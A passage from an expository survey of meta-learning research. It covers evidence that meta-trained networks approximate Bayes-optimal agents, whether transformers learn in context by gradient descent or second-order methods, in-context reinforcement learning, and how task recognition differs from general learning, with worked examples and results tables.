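The trained policy also depends on the training signal, even when the prior and the kind of Bayesian updating stay the same. Ortega and colleagues describe a second procedure, in which the network learns to predict the actions of an expert who knows the current task. When the observations so far don't identify the task, the network's best prediction is a mixture of the experts' actions, weighted by how probable each task is. Drawing actions from that mixture is Thompson sampling, which is not Bayes-optimal for reward.

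### Testing the prediction

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this account on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, the network predicted random draws from coins, three-sided dice, or exponential or normal distributions with unknown parameters. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, the researchers trained ten LSTMs from different random starting weights, with 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits.

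For the prediction tasks, the researchers measured the divergence between the network's probabilities and the Bayesian ones at every step. For the bandit tasks, they compared expected rewards instead of actions, because several policies can be equally good. By these measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. In the plotted examples, the match continued to step 30, ten steps beyond the training length.

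The ten networks behaved differently from one another early in training, then all converged on the Bayes-optimal solution. They learned to handle some parts of the episode before others. The convergence supports the claim that training moves networks towards the Bayesian solution wherever they start. But these are small problems with simple sufficient statistics, and the bandit agents trained for 100 million steps.

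### Mapping one agent's states onto the other's

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states, because agents that behave alike can still work differently. They borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if a function $\phi$ maps every state of $N$ to a state of $M$ that produces the same outputs, and the states still correspond under $\phi$ after both machines receive the same input. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

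Neural networks have continuous states, so the researchers tested this approximately:

1. They gave both agents the same sequence of inputs and recorded their states.
2. They reduced the LSTM's state to its main directions of variation, using as many dimensions as the optimal agent's sufficient statistics have.
3. They trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new episodes, they measured the error in the translated states and the difference between the outputs those states produced and the original outputs.

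Translating the LSTM's states into the optimal agent's worked well by both measures. Translating in the opposite direction sometimes gave noticeably different outputs, probably because the LSTM keeps distinctions it doesn't need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts and so the same state in the optimal agent, but the LSTM may have a different state for each. In that case, no function can translate the optimal agent's one state into both of the LSTM's. This is consistent with the theory, which doesn't require the LSTM to represent equivalent histories by the same state.

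A good score on the state measure is weak evidence that a network learned to keep the counts, because untrained networks sometimes score well too. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to send every history to a different state, so its state is a complete, if disorganised, record of its inputs. A flexible translator can recover the counts from that record. The reduction to a few dimensions is no better as evidence, since those dimensions captured 93 to 98% of the variation in the LSTM's state before training and 88 to 97% after it.

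The translation into the LSTM is more informative because it involves an intervention. The researchers replaced the LSTM's state with one computed from the optimal agent's state, then checked what the LSTM did. The results were also weaker in this direction, perhaps partly because the procedure set all the remaining dimensions to their average values. In the bandit tasks, the trained LSTM generated every test episode, so the comparison covers only the situations that its own choices tend to produce.

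### When the premises fail

Ortega and colleagues assume that training reaches the minimum of the meta-loss, which they acknowledge is a very strong assumption. RL²'s shortfall on 500-pull bandits is one case where the assumption fails. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks and found more such cases.

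One of them was the Tiger problem, in which an agent chooses between two doors. Behind one is a treasure worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger that loses the agent 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen for an unreliable clue. RL² came close to the optimal reward in the easier versions, but not when the tiger could move and the clues were least reliable. It also failed on a version of Wang and colleagues' 11-armed bandit that lacked the separate input for each possible reward. It learned to pull the informative arm first, but did not use the information consistently.

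A network also needs enough memory to carry the statistics. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with networks that received only the last few steps, and these performed much worse. Extending the window to the whole episode almost restored performance on some tasks, but on others it levelled off below the LSTM's. In tasks with no simplifying structure, the number of histories the agent must distinguish grows exponentially with their length. The coin task is easier because many histories are equivalent.

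Binz and Schulz limited the information in their agents' weights. Under a tight limit, the best policy isn't the Bayes-optimal one, because it has to do without calculations that take too many bits. One could call such an agent optimal given its resources, but the original theorem doesn't predict which shortcuts it will take.

The remaining premise is that the tasks at test time come from the prior. When they do, the extra loss from not knowing the task is bounded. The probability a Bayesian predictor gives to a whole sequence is the sum of $P(\theta)P(x|\theta)$ over all tasks, which is at least as large as the true task's term. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor who knows the true task $\theta^*$ by at most $\log\frac{1}{P(\theta^*)}$. With 16 equally likely tasks, not knowing the task adds at most 4 bits to the total loss, however long the sequence. The bound grows as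 $P(\theta^*)$ shrinks, and there is no guarantee for a task with prior probability zero.

Outside familiar tasks, the Bayesian answer may be poor, and the trained network may give a different answer anyway. Suppose a source strictly alternates between heads and tails. The optimal learner for coins of random bias only counts heads and tails, so after ten flips it predicts heads with probability 1/2, and it never learns the pattern. The trained network may not follow this rule. A particular alternating sequence of 20 flips appears only about once in 3.9 million training sequences, so errors on it hardly affect the meta-loss.

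### Training for risk and ambiguity

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises average reward, so it is indifferent between a certain payoff of 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1. It also treats situations it knows nothing about as if its prior covered them. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) changed meta-training to produce agents without these two properties.

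To make agents sensitive to risk, they let the training environment respond to the agent's own expectations. If an action $a$ normally leads to outcome $o$ with probability $T(o|a)$, and the agent currently values that outcome at $\hat V(o)$, the modified probability is

$$\rho(o\,|\,a)\propto T(o\,|\,a)\,e^{\beta\hat V(o)}.$$

A negative $\beta$ lowers the probability of outcomes the agent values. For small $\beta$, the agent learns to value an action at roughly its mean payoff plus $\beta$ times the payoff's variance. For example, if a bet has an even chance of winning or losing 1, setting $\beta=-0.5$ lowers the chance of winning to 27% and the bet's value from 0 to $-0.46$. A guaranteed payoff keeps its value because there is no other outcome to make more likely.

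The researchers trained agents to choose between two urns of ten marbles. Green marbles paid 1, white ones 0, and red ones $-1$. In the tests, one urn held only white marbles and the other could have any of 66 compositions. Agents trained with $\beta=-1$ mostly chose the white urn, those trained with $\beta=0$ were nearly risk-neutral, and willingness to gamble increased with $\beta$. These agents also learned what earned reward in their training environment, and the cautious ones had trained where chance outcomes were skewed against them, so the result extends the basic account more than it contradicts it.

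Ambiguity differs from risk in that the probabilities are unknown. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's argument that no single prior can explain how people react to ambiguity. People avoid betting on an urn of unknown composition, and they still avoid it after the winning and losing colours swap. A belief that the urn holds few winning marbles could explain the first choice, but someone with that belief should prefer the urn after the swap.

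To solve this, the researchers trained 20 agents separately on red, white and green marbles. These agents agreed about familiar urns but disagreed about urns with unfamiliar colours. The researchers then trained another agent, with blue marbles as well, that saw only the average and spread of the 20 agents' value estimates. This agent later avoided urns with yellow marbles, which none of the agents had seen, if blue marbles had lost points, and sought out those urns if blue marbles had brought high rewards. The same procedure worked in a grid world where the unfamiliar objects were grey marbles.

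The final agent had apparently learned a general response to disagreement among the other 20 agents. This goes beyond standard meta-training, but the response still depends on which unfamiliar things the agent met in training. If those were pleasant, the agent will approach new unfamiliar things even when they may be dangerous.

### Behaving like a Bayesian and containing one

Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that an agent can act as if it held probabilistic beliefs without computing them. For up to 20 coin flips, a table with 231 entries, one for each possible pair of heads and tails counts, would give every optimal prediction. The table would contain no prior or likelihood, and looking up an entry would not involve applying Bayes' rule. A trained network could work more like that table than like a program that performs explicit Bayesian inference, and its predictions on those sequences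 would be the same.

Experiments by Kuo and colleagues offer some evidence on whether the difference matters for new tasks. They compared RL² with an agent of the same architecture that also learned to predict its next observation and reward. Only the prediction loss trained this agent's memory, and the reward trained only the part that chose actions. Both agents earned nearly optimal rewards on most tasks, but in the simulation test the predictive agent's compressed state was closer to the Bayesian beliefs. The researchers then raised the accuracy of the clues in the moving-tiger task from 70% to 80% without retraining the agents. The predictive agent scored $-15.9$, close to optimal, and RL² scored $-25.6$. But RL² had already fallen short of the optimal reward on the 70% version, so its lower score may partly reflect incomplete training rather than the form of its memory.

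The argument about the meta-loss doesn't depend on the architecture, so it should also apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer has no recurrent state and refers back to all the earlier items in its input. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) ran a similar test on a transformer, using mixtures of task families where the model had to work out both the family and the particular task. The transformer's error closely followed that of the Bayesian predictor for the mixture, and with enough examples it approached the error of a predictor that knew the family from the start.

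Such comparisons need a known posterior, the distribution over tasks that remains after seeing the evidence. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that tests on natural language can't distinguish Bayesian computation from heuristics or memorised templates, because nobody knows the true posterior for natural language. Even in artificial tasks, average error can miss differences in what learners believe. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two unknown weights whose sum is about 1. One learner might believe that both weights are near 0.5, and another that one is near 1 and the other near 0, without knowing which. Both would predict an average difference of 0 between the weights, but the second learner expects the difference to be near 1 or near $-1$.

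Aswadi and colleagues recover a transformer's implied beliefs from the sequences it generates. They give it some coin flips, let it generate a long continuation, and record the share of heads in the whole sequence. Each share is one draw from the transformer's implied posterior over $\theta$, or from its implied prior if the input was empty. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the draws closely matched the correct posterior, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18. The recovered prior was close to the correct one, which is uniform.

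This test is stricter than comparing average predictions, but it still uses only the transformer's outputs. It can therefore show which beliefs would explain the sequences, but not whether any part of the network represents those beliefs. It also assumes that the order of the flips doesn't affect the transformer's predictions, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee.

The method also reproduced a known departure from the theory. If training uses a finite list of tasks, the optimal learner's prior covers only that list. But when the list is long enough, transformers behave as if any task from the wider family were possible. The theory's assumption that training fully minimises the meta-loss therefore fails, though the resulting generality may be useful. At intermediate list lengths, transformers learn the general solution first, and further training replaces it with the restricted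 one.

Trained networks can also depart from Bayesian prediction on unfamiliar tasks. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which capable transformers matched Bayesian predictors on the function families used in training but deviated from them on others. The paper therefore tests networks against Bayesian prediction without assuming that they work that way. This seems right, because the theorem specifies only which predictions minimise the meta-loss, and many different computations can produce or approximate them. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) mentions one candidate, the hypothesis that transformers with too little capacity for exact Bayesian prediction approximate it by gradient descent.

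## Whether transformers run gradient descent on their context

In-context learning is a sequence model's improvement on a task from examples in its input, without changes to its weights. One proposed explanation is that transformers approximate Bayesian prediction by gradient descent. In the exact form of this proposal, the transformer's activations encode a second, much smaller model, and each layer improves that model by a gradient step on the examples in the input. The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent can mean that some setting of the weights makes a transformer work this way, that ordinary training finds such a setting, or that large language models do this when they learn from examples in a prompt. The evidence is strong for the first claim, mixed for the second in models trained on artificial data, and thin for the third.

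### Attention as a gradient step

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. An attention layer multiplies these vectors by trained matrices to produce a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each token, and a query $q$ for the token it is updating. It then adds a sum of the form

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$$

to that token's vector. This version is called linear attention, a simplification that most of the theory relies on. Standard attention first turns the scores $k_i\cdot q$ into proportions with a softmax.

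Suppose the input contains example pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, and the small model is a matrix $W$ that predicts $Wx$. Its least-squares loss is $L(W)=\frac12\sum_i\|y_i-Wx_i\|^2$, and one gradient step of size $\eta$ from $W_0$ gives

$$W_1=W_0+\eta\sum_i(y_i-W_0x_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

For a new input $x$, the improved model therefore predicts

$$W_1x=W_0x+\sum_i\eta\,(y_i-W_0x_i)\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The sum is linear attention with $x_i$ as the key, $x$ as the query and the scaled error on each example as the value. The layer computes the effect of $W_1$ on the prediction without having to compute $W_1$ itself.

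For the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and a starting weight of 0, the gradient is $-(2\times1+4\times2)=-10$. With a step size of 0.1, one step gives a weight of 1, which predicts 3 at $x=3$. The attention sum is also $0.1\times(2\times3+4\times6)=3$. The pairs fit $y=2x$, so the right answer is 6 and one step gets halfway there. Further steps would bring the weight to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) proves by construction that a transformer can take a gradient step if its attention is linear and each token contains both an input and its answer. The same architecture can also represent many other procedures, so the proof doesn't show which one training will find.

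### What one trained layer learns

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect a single layer of linear attention to implement gradient descent. But theorems of this kind mostly concern models trained on regression problems presented as examples, where the outer loop directly optimizes in-context learning, whereas language models are trained to predict the next token.

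Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next vector in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix $W$, plus noise. The researchers drew a new random $W$ for every sequence, so the network had to infer it from the earlier vectors and could not memorise it. In a harder kind, the network saw only part of the underlying state, and in another, the state also passed through a random nonlinear function at every step. They used the term "mesa-optimizer" for the procedure they were looking for, because training would produce it without anyone building it in.

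The match was nearly exact with one layer of linear attention. The researchers supplied tokens that each already contained the current vector and the previous one. After training, the layer's matrices had the structure expected from the construction, and its loss equalled that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting weights. Because training had also chosen the small model's starting weights, the researchers describe the result as an in-context version of MAML.

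Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, analysed a single linear layer on noise-free sequences $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$, where $W$ multiplies each coordinate by a complex number of absolute value 1. They proved that the layer converges to one step of gradient descent if the coordinates of the first vector are independent with mean zero and training starts from matrices with a certain diagonal structure.

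The learned step can still predict badly. When the first vector comes from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the layer's prediction averages only one fifth of the true next value, however long the context. The cause is the compromise from the worked example with two quadratic bowls, where the best single step size was $\mathbb{E}[a^2]/\mathbb{E}[a^3]$ for curvature $a$. Here the curvature along each coordinate is the square of its starting value $x$, so the best step size for long sequences is

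$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]}=\frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6}=\frac{1}{5\sigma^2}.$$

A few large coordinates keep the step small for all the others. If every starting vector has just one non-zero coordinate, always of the same magnitude, one step size works for all of them and the layer predicts correctly.

Zheng and colleagues also studied sequences that always start with a vector of ones, which violates their condition. They proved that the layer doesn't learn plain gradient descent on these sequences unless the training procedure suppresses the off-diagonal gradients. In simulations with five-dimensional vectors, it learned something closer to preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that rescales its directions. They report a related result for regression, where a single layer learns a preconditioned step when the inputs are correlated. So the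 algorithm that the layer learns depends on the data, even in the most favourable architecture.

### Deeper networks

Repeating the one-layer construction doesn't exactly reproduce repeated gradient descent in a model that predicts the next token. Each token can use information only from earlier ones, so the errors stored at early tokens come from a small model that has seen fewer examples. Von Oswald and colleagues expected this biased procedure to be slow and constructed a better one.

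In the example, the squares of the inputs add up to 5. Dividing the gradient of $-10$ by 5, instead of multiplying it by 0.1, gives a weight of 2 in a single step, which is exactly right. With vectors, the 5 becomes a matrix, and the step needs its inverse. If the columns of $S$ are the inputs so far, the network needs to compute

$$\Big(SS^{\top}+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}x,$$

where $1/\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. In the construction, successive attention layers improve an approximation to this vector, and a final layer takes one gradient step. With many layers, the result approaches the exact least-squares solution.

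The evidence that trained networks do this is less direct than for a single layer. In a six-layer linear network, the trained matrices were so regular that 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss in performance. But the researchers found the resulting formula too complicated to match to their construction, so they turned to probes. A probe is a simple linear function trained to estimate a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Probes for the next vector and for the preconditioned input above both became more accurate at deeper layers and with longer contexts.

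The first probe would get more accurate in later layers of any network that refines its prediction layer by layer. Finding the preconditioned input is more specific evidence, because a network that retrieved similar past vectors would not need to compute it. A network with $k$ layers also had almost the same error at each context length as $k$ steps of the construction. The researchers had tuned the construction's settings for performance, not to imitate the network.

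Standard three- and seven-layer transformers, with softmax attention and tokens that contain only the current vector, gave similar results. Their first layer learned to copy the previous vector into each token, which creates the input–answer pairs that the construction requires. When the vectors had enough dimensions, a linear layer could replace any one softmax layer after the first, with little loss of performance. The trained network could also solve regression problems it had never trained on, but imperfectly, because it treated every pair of neighbouring tokens as an example. Given a sequence $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2$, it also tried to predict $x_2$ from $y_1$. Training a separator token to place between the pairs improved the results considerably.

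All this supports the view that the networks solve a least-squares problem in their activations, but it is weaker evidence about how they solve it. If the noise and the prior over $W$ are normal, penalised least squares also gives the Bayesian answer, and many different computations can approximate it.

### Gradient descent or something faster

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that networks with several layers implement a second-order method and not gradient descent. The difference is in how fast the error shrinks. Newton's method for finding the inverse of 5 starts from a guess $z$ and replaces it with $z(2-5z)$. Using $10z$ as the weight in the example gives

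| Step | Weight by gradient descent | Weight by Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent halves the relative error at every step, while Newton's method squares it. If each layer is one step, the error would fall by very different amounts over the same number of layers, depending on which method the transformer runs.

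A transformer can also represent the faster method. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that two layers of linear attention can perform one step of Newton's method for matrix inversion. With additional ReLU layers, a transformer can approximate a second-order method for logistic regression, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation for why networks trained on linear data behave like Newton's method. It also finds that on mixtures of linear problems, the networks learn optimization algorithms with many settings tuned during training.

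The two sides are more similar than the papers' titles suggest. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction also relies on an approximate inverse, and it improves on plain gradient descent for the same reason Newton's method does. The two sides disagree about how quickly the approximation improves from layer to layer. "Gradient descent" in the narrow sense therefore seems to describe a single layer well but deeper networks poorly.

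For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes kernel gradient descent, which replaces the product $x_i\cdot x$ with a more general measure of similarity. This suits softmax attention, whose weights depend nonlinearly on similarity.

### Layers that optimize by design

If transformers need many layers to approximate a least-squares solution, an architecture could include one layer that computes it exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer, the mesa-layer. At every token it finds the matrix

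$$\hat\Phi=\arg\min_{\Phi}\;\tfrac12\sum_i\|v_i-\Phi k_i\|^2+\tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$$

and outputs $\hat\Phi q$. It updates the solution from one token to the next instead of starting again, which keeps memory use constant. But in its original form the calculation has to run token by token, which makes training slow on current hardware. The earlier Delta-Net takes a single gradient step per token, which is cheaper but less accurate. MesaNet (2025) and test-time-training layers belong to the same family. In all of them, the layer's memory is a small model that the layer fits to the tokens as they arrive.

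These architectures have optimization built in, so they aren't evidence that it emerges from training. Even an untrained mesa-layer solves a least-squares problem. The outer loop only determines what the keys, values and queries contain, and therefore which least-squares problem the layer solves.

Von Oswald and colleagues used the mesa-layer as an indirect test, reasoning that if ordinary transformers approximate least squares, a network with an exact solver should beat them. A two-layer network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer performed best on all three kinds of sequence, and standard transformers approached its performance as they got deeper. But an exact least-squares solver would do well on such sequences whatever algorithm ordinary transformers use.

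### Reinforcement learning in context

Three theoretical papers from May 2026 extend the constructions to reinforcement learning. The simplest case is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates how much reward a fixed policy will collect from each state. Let $x_j$ be a vector of features that describes the state at step $j$, and let $w\cdot x_j$ be the estimated value. The TD error is the same gap that trains an actor-critic agent,

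$$\delta_j=r_{j+1}+\gamma\,w\cdot x_{j+1}-w\cdot x_j,$$

and the update over $n$ steps of experience is $w\leftarrow w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j\delta_jx_j$. It resembles the least-squares step, but it isn't true gradient descent, because the target also depends on $w$ and the update ignores that.

Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* that one layer of linear attention can compute this update exactly. Each token contains $x_j$, $\gamma x_{j+1}$ and $r_{j+1}$, and a final token contains 1 and the current $w$. With the right matrices, the score between token $j$ and the final token is $\delta_j$, and the value is $\alpha x_j$. The network appends the new $w$ to its input as another token and repeats the process, much as a language model writes out intermediate steps.

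They proved that the estimation error falls geometrically with the number of repetitions until it reaches a floor, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The theorem assumes a sufficiently small step size, enough experience, and a policy under which the agent keeps returning to every state. A separate theorem shows that the constructed weights minimise a training loss as the number of repetitions grows. They are therefore one possible endpoint of training, but the theorem doesn't show that training reaches them. In experiments on a small standard problem, with every matrix entry free to change, training did produce the predicted pattern.

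Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, replaced linear attention with softmax. Each layer performs one update, which changes a state's value estimate by a weighted average of the TD errors, with more weight on similar states. Their convergence theorem assumes that the experience covers every state and that more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of each state's attention weight falls on that state itself. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, that is over 95%, so the network hardly generalises between states and almost keeps a separate table entry for each.

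They also proved that the constructed weights minimise a training loss in the limit of long contexts and then many layers. Their bound contains the term $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}/n$, where $n$ is the context length. For 15 layers and $\gamma=0.9$, this term is about $10^{15}/n$, so the bound guarantees nothing at practical context lengths, though real networks may need far less experience than this worst case implies.

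Both papers cover only the evaluation of a fixed policy. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) gives constructions for actor-critic and SARSA, two methods that also improve the policy. SARSA learns a value for each action in each state and is named after the sequence its update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action.

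Their training procedure computes the correct SARSA or actor-critic update and trains the network to reproduce it. Gradient descent on this imitation loss provably converges if the weights start close to a solution and the training tasks are varied enough for every part of the update to matter. In experiments, weights initialized to small random values still converged to the predicted structure after 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions. On 100 new tasks, the network followed the analytical algorithm closely, but a single-head version with softmax attention fell short of it.

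Since the training target is the algorithm itself, this shows that a transformer can learn a known update rule from demonstrations. It doesn't explain agents like RL², which train only on reward. In the actor-critic case, part of the computation is also done in advance, because the input includes quantities already calculated from the policy. When Liang and Lai replaced these with raw features, the network no longer recovered the exact update.

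### What this implies for language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), by Shen and colleagues, questions whether the results carry over to real language models. In the artificial sequences, unlike in text, one linear rule generates every token, so predicting the next token is already a regression problem. The constructions also need matrices made almost entirely of zeros and scaled identity blocks, and there may be no linear layer that fits a language model's computation as well as it fits these small networks.

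One simple test is to reorder the examples. The gradient step adds up contributions from all the examples, so swapping $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ changes nothing. If a language model's answer depends on the order of the examples in its prompt, the model is not computing that sum. It could still be updating on one example at a time, since the result of those updates can depend on order, so the test rules out only one version of the hypothesis.

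Another possible test is to compare a language model's answers when examples are in its prompt with its answers after fine-tuning on the same examples. Different answers would refute the idea that prompting imitates fine-tuning, but not the construction, in which the gradient step updates a small model inside the activations rather than the transformer's own weights.

The best-known mechanism of in-context learning in language models is the induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds earlier tokens similar to the current one and predicts what followed them. In-context learning improves at the same time as induction heads appear during training. The circuit's first layer copies the previous token, as in von Oswald and colleagues' networks, but an induction head then retrieves a match, whereas a least-squares learner fits a rule. On linear sequences, retrieval got worse as the number of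 dimensions grew, while least squares hardly did, so training on them would favor fitting a rule. In text, where names and phrases recur exactly, retrieval may often be the better method.

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* calls the exact mechanism of in-context learning in language models a major open problem. Testing the gradient-descent hypothesis in those models would require specifying what the small model is, which loss it minimises and where in the activations its predictions appear. Researchers could specify all three in the linear experiments because they had chosen the rule that generated the data.

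## Recognising a known task or learning a new one

A network whose error falls while its weights stay frozen must be using the examples in its input, which it could do in two ways. In **task recognition**, the inner learner identifies a task it was trained on and applies an answer already stored in its weights. In **general learning**, it learns a mapping that was absent from meta-training. The 2001 network that identified which of 16 Boolean functions it was given was doing task recognition.

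Recognising a known task becomes more like learning a new one as the task distribution widens. Suppose every task is a line through the origin, $y=wx$, and meta-training used only the slopes $-2$ and 3. A learner that stores both slopes needs one example to choose between them, and it fails on a slope of 1. If the training slopes are instead all 10,001 multiples of 0.001 from $-5$ to 5, the same procedure, choosing the stored slope that fits best, gets within 0.0005 of any slope in that range. On a new slope such as 2.7183, its predictions are practically the same as those of a learner that calculates $w=y/x$.

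A task with a slope of 50 separates the two learners, because the recogniser answers 5 and the other learner answers 50. But calculating $y/x$ works for any slope only if the task is a line through the origin. If the task is $y=x^2$, the example $(2,4)$ gives a slope of 2 and a prediction of 6 at $x=3$, where the right answer is 9. A test of general learning therefore needs a task with a new rule, not just new numbers in a familiar rule. No learner can pass this test for every rule, so generality is a matter of degree, and the important detail of any experiment is which tasks the researchers held out of training. In the standard procedure that Hoppmann and Scholz formalise, the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, which usually means that only the numbers are new.

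### More tasks and more memory

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made as many tasks as they wanted from the MNIST digits. For each task, they multiplied every image by a new random matrix and shuffled the ten labels, so the threes might all be labelled 7. The images looked like noise, but those of the same digit still resembled one another within a task. A transformer received the images in sequence, each with the correct label of the previous image, and predicted the current label.

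To measure learning within a task, the researchers subtracted the accuracy of the first prediction from that of the last. The transformer's behaviour changed as they increased the number of meta-training tasks:

- With few tasks, it memorised them all. It did well on them from the first image and didn't improve after that.
- With more tasks, it improved within each sequence, but only on tasks from meta-training. This is task recognition.
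- With at least $2^{13}$, or 8,192, tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new transformations of MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

The table shows accuracy on the hundredth image after meta-training on MNIST. Guessing would give about 10%. SGD trains an ordinary classifier on the same 99 examples, and VSML is an earlier LSTM design whose parameter sharing is intended to help generalization.

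| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| SGD | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |

The model couldn't have scored 62% on clothing by recalling stored answers about digits, so this is good evidence of general learning, though it is less clear how general. The transformer may have learned a method like giving each image the label of the most similar earlier images, which would work to some extent on all these data sets. Every test was also a ten-way classification with inputs of a fixed size, and Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that other input and output sizes are a limitation.

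The scores on colour photographs are low partly because 99 examples provide little information about them. The random matrices also scramble the pixels, so the transformer can't use general knowledge about pictures. When the researchers replaced the raw pixels with features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 examples rose to about 45%, although meta-training still used only MNIST.

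Because the LSTM did poorly, the team compared architectures by the size of their state, meaning all the numbers that carry information from earlier examples to the next prediction. State size predicted accuracy much better than the number of weights did. An LSTM has to fit everything into one hidden state of fixed size, while a transformer keeps keys and values for every earlier item in every layer. Recognising one of 8,192 tasks takes only 13 bits of memory, but a general learner has to store what it has learned about an unfamiliar data set.

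General learning was also slow to appear. In one run the meta-loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. With small batches or very many tasks, some runs were still on this plateau when they ended at 50,000 steps, so a negative result from a short run is weak evidence that general learning won't appear. Using the same label order for part of every batch removed the plateau. The transformer memorised that easy part first, then learned the general solution.

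### A threshold in linear regression

In linear regression, researchers can calculate the best possible predictions for both a recogniser and a general learner. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used this to study the transition more precisely in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a vector $w$ of eight numbers, and the transformer had to predict $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise from up to 16 examples. Meta-training used a fixed list of $M$ vectors drawn from a normal distribution, and the tests used new vectors from the same distribution.

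The optimal recogniser averages the listed vectors, giving more weight to those that fit:

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}.$$

$E_i$ is the total squared error of vector $i$ on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The optimal learner for the whole normal distribution is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on large weights,

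$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs. This formula doesn't use the list at all.

With up to about 64 listed vectors, the transformer matched the recogniser and did badly on new vectors. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. To locate the change, the researchers kept each list fixed and trained on more sequences from it. With lists of up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) vectors, more training brought the transformer closer to the recogniser, as expected, since the recogniser's predictions minimise the training loss. From $2^{15}$ (32,768) vectors on, more training brought it closer to ridge regression instead. A smaller transformer made the switch between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ vectors.

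In the example with 10,001 slopes, a recogniser did well on new tasks because its list left no gaps. That can't explain the transformer's performance here, because at the threshold the optimal recogniser still did much worse than ridge regression on new vectors. The transformer also beat a smoothed recogniser, which allows for vectors near the listed ones. And when the vectors grew from 8 to 32 numbers, the threshold rose only from about $2^{14}$ to about $2^{16}$, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

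It is less clear why training ends at the general solution when another has a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues suspect implicit regularization, a tendency of training to favour some solutions without an explicit penalty. In line with this, an explicit penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, though it also made predictions worse. Enlarging the small transformer raised its threshold, perhaps because a larger network can store a longer list. Training small transformers four times as long left the threshold unchanged, but no finite run can rule out a change with longer training.

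Raventós and colleagues describe the test vectors as "fundamentally new tasks", but only the numbers in them were new. Every test was linear regression with the same noise and input distribution. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a whole family of tasks from a sample of its members, but not what it would do outside that family.

### Imitating an agent that learns

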